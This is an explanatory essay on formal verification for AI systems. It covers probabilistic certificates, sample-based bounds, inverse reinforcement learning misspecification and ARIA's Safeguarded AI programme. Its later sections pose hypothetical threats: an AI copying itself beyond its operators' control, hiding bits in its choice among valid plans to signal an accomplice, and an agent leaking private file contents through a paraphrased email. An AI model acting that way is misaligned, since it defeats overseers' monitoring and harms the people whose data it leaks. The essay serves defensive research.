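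The 2024 rule also had a gap on the probability-one side, since it can fail on a system that meets its specification. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the example of a gambler who bets $1 at a time, on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavourable coin while in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt for good. But the 2024 rule would require the budget to fall by a fixed average amount in each solvent round, which is possible only if the average number of solvent rounds is finite. Here that average is infinite, so no certificate of that kind can exist.

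Abate and Ichtchenko give new rules for systems whose states can be listed in a sequence, such as fortunes counted in whole dollars. Under these rules, a certificate always exists if the specification holds with probability one. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates exist for bounds as close to that probability as one likes. Part of the argument also works for continuous states, such as a temperature or a robot's position, but the last step relies on termination rules that are complete only for states that can be listed. The existence of such certificates therefore remains unproved for continuous states. The results also leave open whether the certificate has a form that a computer can search for.

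### Bounds from sampled runs

Every method described so far needs equations for the system, but Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) do not use them in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*. They draw starting states independently from a fixed distribution, record the path from each one for a limited number of steps, and train a neural certificate on those paths. For example, a certificate for safety over 100 steps could be required to be at most 0 at every initial state, be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and rise by less than 0.01 per step. A path that meets these conditions cannot reach an unsafe state within the 100 steps.

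No SMT solver checks whether this holds on all other paths, so the result is a "probably approximately correct" bound. "Approximately" means that a new path may break the conditions with a small probability, and "probably" means that the bound on this probability holds with a stated confidence.

A network could memorise its training paths, so the bound has to account for how many of them shaped the certificate. Rickard and colleagues track a subset of the paths that alone would have led the same training procedure to the same certificate. If this subset is small, the other paths are almost like fresh tests that the certificate has passed. Training may discard paths that it cannot satisfy, but these count toward the subset and so weaken the bound.

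Their formula contains the number of paths, the size of the subset and the confidence level, but not the number of state variables. This lets the method handle systems that are too large for solvers, although a more complicated system may need a larger subset. But the engineer has to assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the samples. Testing depends on the same assumption, so both can fail when conditions change or an attacker chooses the starting state.

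For a fixed system, the certificate may give less assurance than a plain test. If 50 of 1,000 paths belong to the subset, the formula can't give a bound below 5%. An engineer who just checked 1,000 paths against the specification and found no failures could state a bound of about 0.5% with 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge this alternative. They prefer a certificate because it is of interest in itself and could later help with designing controllers. That seems a reasonable research aim, but it does not yet benefit the user.

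### Carrying a bound over to a new policy

A test result normally applies only to the policy that the engineer tested, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a bound for a new policy before anyone runs it. They start from a base policy whose failure rate they have already bounded by sampling. The new policy must never choose any action with more than α times the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the base policy gives it in the same state. Over an episode of T steps, the bounds satisfy

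ε_task = ε_base × α^T,

where ε_base is the bound for the base policy and ε_task the bound for the new one. The probability of a whole path is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, and each of the T choices is at most α times as likely as before. Any failing path is therefore at most α^T times as likely, and so is failure as a whole.

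In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of ε_base = 0.009 on its probability of failure, with only a one-in-ten-million chance that sampling error had made the bound too low. Some of those runs must have failed, since the bound would have been about 0.0016 if none had. The new policy was meant to be faster. At each step, a small optimisation replaced its original distribution over actions with the closest one that respected the limit α.

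The exponent makes the bound loosen quickly as episodes get longer. With ε_base = 0.009, the formula gives:

| Steps per episode | Bound when α = 1.05 | Largest α that keeps the bound at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.27 |
| 21 | 2.5% | 1.12 |
| 50 | 10.3% | 1.05 |
| 100 | none (above 100%) | 1.02 |

Cloete and colleagues therefore made the robot decide a tenth as often as usual and limited episodes to 21 steps. With α = 1.12, the average successful run shortened by about 2%, from 14.0 to 13.7 steps, but the risk bound rose from 0.9% to about 10%. At α = 1.25, the bound was useless because it reached 100%.

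The real risk grew much less. For a policy trained with the limit in place and tested for 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on the risk was still about 2.5% at α = 100, and the policy needed only 12 steps on average. Anyone willing to run the new policy first would learn far more from testing it than from the formula. The formula is useful when even the first runs have to be safe, for instance when a robot trained in simulation moves to a real building.

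The same theorem can cover a change in the environment if the engineer can put an upper bound on how many times more likely each outcome has become. If the original runs included no snow, no finite bound will cover a snowy road.

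## How far can these guarantees reach toward advanced AI?

Abate's 2025 paper on neural proofs is about cyber-physical systems, and he makes no claim in it about language models. But the limits he admits there all become more serious as systems grow.

The number of states in a formal abstraction grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called "state-space explosion". If an engineer divides the range of each variable into 100 cells, a system with two variables has 100² = 10,000 cells and a system with eight has 100⁸ = 10¹⁶. Storing one byte for each of those 10¹⁶ cells would take ten petabytes, and a random system also needs probabilities for the moves between cells. According to Abate, the best algorithms either produce small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. The problem is worse for text than for temperature, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000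 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of eight tokens.

Certificates avoid dividing the state space into cells, but they still have to be checked, and Abate writes of an "acute need" for methods that scale, for example ones based on SMT solvers. The largest benchmark for the tool Fossil has eight variables. Using samples instead of a solver helps with larger systems but gives a weaker guarantee. Abate also notes that many proof rules are only known to be sufficient, so a specification may hold even if no certificate exists. He describes the search for necessary rules as newer and less explored.

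Abate treats AI modules as black boxes, which is the most important limit for advanced AI. A developer could in principle write out a large language model as a formula, as Fossil does with small neural controllers, but the formula would be far too big for these solvers.

One way around this is to prove something about a checker that stands between the AI and the world. Suppose a language model decides whether to run the office heater, and a simple program overrides it by forcing the heater on below 19 °C and off above 20.5 °C. Between those readings the model is free to choose. The lowest reading that can follow a free choice is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, and the highest is 0.95 × 20.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 21.975. The forced choices also keep the room between 18 and 22, so the proof holds whatever the model does and however large it is. But the proof covers only the heater. If the language model can also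 send emails, a proof about those would need a specification for emails and a model of how they affect the people who read them.

### Learning a specification from behaviour

Nobody can write down everything that people want, so some researchers hope that machines can infer it from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm has to assume how people turn their preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when that assumption is wrong, as it nearly always will be for humans.

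In their framework, a person has a true reward function R* and follows a rule g, so the algorithm sees the behaviour g(R*). The algorithm assumes a different rule f and settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate ask which differences between f and g do no harm. They use two standards. The weaker one requires R′ to have the same best policies as R*, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. These are their results for the three most common assumptions:

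| Assumption about the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong "temperature", the number that sets how consistent the person is |
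| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates quite a lot of error under the weaker standard, but only if the algorithm has the right discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards) and the right model of how actions change the environment. If either is wrong, none of the three assumptions guarantees even that the algorithm gets the best policies right.

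Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a nearly correct discount rate need not lead to a similar reward function, though in 2022 they had thought it "presumably" would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can still be at least 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors in the model of the environment.

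A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman can gain 100 units of reward now in return for losing 106 next month, and that she multiplies next month's rewards by 0.95. The loan is worth 100 − 0.95 × 106 = −0.7 to her. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of one, she declines it about two times in three. An algorithm that knows the value of the 100 units but assumes a discount factor of 0.96 infers from her behaviour that she would lose only 104.9 next month, since 100 − 0.96 × 104.9 is also about −0.7. If a planner then uses this figure with the correct factor of 0.95, it values the loan at +0.35 and accepts it on her behalf. A smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same mistake if the sums were larger.

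Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences both choose almost at random, so an algorithm can easily confuse them, though neither person loses much from the mistake. Skalse and Abate also point out that their results cover the worst case over a wide range of reward functions. An algorithm that could rule out most of these might do better, but its designer would have to be sure that it hadn't ruled out the true one. They recommend using the technique cautiously and perhaps combining it with other data.

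Neither paper deals with formal verification, but both seem clearly relevant to it. A verifier takes the specification as an input and has no other information about what people want. In the loan example, it could correctly prove that accepting has a positive value under the inferred reward function. A better solver or a tighter bound would only increase confidence in that wrong conclusion.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by writing the specification themselves. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI stress that they need only a description of the states a system must avoid, not a formula for all human preferences. This works well when harm has a measurable boundary, such as the safe frequency range of a power grid, but badly for something like misinformation, because even an authentic photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

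### Modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build such a model for the threats that worry people most. They point out that engineers today mostly use formal verification to prove properties of software. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover short circuits or the physical descent.

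The critics also use biology to show how large the gap is. A proof that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful seems to require predicting what a new virus would do inside a human body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Supporters reply that a guarantee needs a conservative model, which can leave out most of the detail. The heating proof, for example, shows only that the temperature stays between two limits, without predicting what it will be. For viruses, they suggest comparing every protein that a DNA sequence codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and refusing to make the sequence if any pair might let a virus in. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

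The reply is right in principle, and it replaces an impossible simulation with a very large number of smaller problems. But somebody still has to show that the comparison never misses a dangerous pair. A sequence can also do harm in other ways, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA, and the model is conservative only about the dangers its builders thought of.

Supporters propose handling the dangers they missed with a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a backup controller when the two disagree. The guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks the model. Some critics object that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee could be trusted, but this seems mistaken because it overlooks that dependence.

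A bigger difficulty is that the monitor can detect a problem too late. When someone opens the office window on a freezing day, the monitor detects nothing until the temperature reads 16 °C, which already breaks the specification. Running the heater constantly as a backup does not help either, because with the window open and 0 °C outside, the room still cools toward 10 °C.

A more careful design requires a proof, before each action, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. This makes verification much easier, because the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. The design suits a power grid, where operators can disconnect a faulty controller and use an older one. It is much less clear what the backup would be if an AI system had already copied itself to computers that its operators do not control.

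An AI system might also hide information in an answer that passes every check. If 1,024 delivery plans all satisfy the specification, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits to an accomplice. Supporters suggest demanding a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or withhold it. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer. Engineers could add a tie-breaking rule, such as "the cheapest plan, and the first alphabetically if several cost the same", but proving that no cheaper plan exists may be much harder than proving that a given plan is safe.

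Supporters and critics agree on more than they appear to. Supporters accept that natural language is too open a domain for this approach and do not propose it for chatbots. They also do not expect to prove anything about the weights of a very large model. They intend it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists already understand well.

Critics complain that advocates cite frontier AI to explain why guarantees are important, but closed domains to explain why they are feasible. This seems a fair criticism of the broader claims. The best answer is that secure infrastructure limits the damage any AI system can do, including one with no guarantee.

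### SAINT and ARIA's change of course

Abate's own project on AI agents is part of Safeguarded AI, a programme that has moved toward this answer. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a list of the teams it funds for theory, names Abate as the leader of the active project "SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs – Formal certification of AI agents in the world". Giacobbe leads another project, on supermartingale certificates.

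All 22 theory teams on the list share the task of defining languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates that a computer can check efficiently. SAINT's title suggests that Abate wants to extend his certificates from controllers to AI agents, though this is an inference from the title alone.

The programme originally planned, in early 2024, to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers". Like the override on the office heater, a gatekeeper checks an AI system's proposed actions against a world model and a specification before they take effect.

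In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

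ARIA has also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, the kind of system Abate mostly studies. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that the plan had assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. This is a serious problem for gatekeepers in general, since anyone who can download a capable model can run it without a gatekeeper.

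The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI produces. An AI agent writes software and a proof that the software meets its specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Like Fossil's learner, the agent does not have to be trustworthy. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight such cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

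There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components withstood expert attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs took so much human labour that the method did not spread widely, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

The new aim is more modest, because a proof that a program is secure does not show that the AI that wrote it is safe. It is probably also more achievable, because programmers can often state exactly what software should do, and they know the rules of the programming language far better than anyone knows the rules of a human body. Ammann accepts that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully. Critics had also asked how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to the system in front of them, and she lists this as an open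 problem.

Abate's methods still have a place in the plan. Ammann calls neural certificates "a promising alternative approach" for systems with neural controllers, such as a network that keeps a power grid stable. Her reading list includes an early paper on Lyapunov networks by Abate and three colleagues. She argues that a certificate is far easier to check than to find, though Fossil's running times do not really support this yet. She hopes to return to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature.

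### Certifying frontier models

Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, makes a much bolder claim. In the abstract of his keynote talk *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026), he rejects the common view that formal methods are too rigid and too hard to scale for language models and agents. He says his methods can certify properties such as whether a model writes secure code and how likely it is to cause catastrophic harm in conversation. He also says they can steer a model's output to satisfy formal constraints and produce agents that "provably adhere" to constraints on privacy and misalignment.

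Singh says the certificates give "stronger generalization guarantees" than benchmarks and red-teaming. He does not specify in the abstract whether they come from proofs or samples. But a generalization guarantee is normally a statistical bound on how a system will behave on new inputs from a stated distribution, so the certificates are probably closer to the sample-based ones of Rickard and colleagues than to Fossil's proofs. That would explain how they can apply to a system that no SMT solver could handle.

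For example, an engineer could define a random procedure that generates conversations, draw 10,000 of them and find that none ends in catastrophic advice. With 99% confidence, the failure rate across all conversations the procedure could generate is then below about 0.046%. This is more informative than a score on a fixed list of questions because it applies to conversations nobody has tried. But if a model had a million such conversations a day, the bound would still allow about 460 failures a day. It would also not apply to an attacker who writes prompts the procedure would rarely or never produce.

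Singh's claims about steering and constraining models could involve stronger guarantees. If a program blocks every output that breaks a formal rule, the rule holds for all inputs, regardless of the model's size or who writes the prompts. The difficulty is again in the specification. An engineer could prove that a checker always stops an agent from sending files marked "private" outside a company, but the agent could still read a file and describe its contents in an email.
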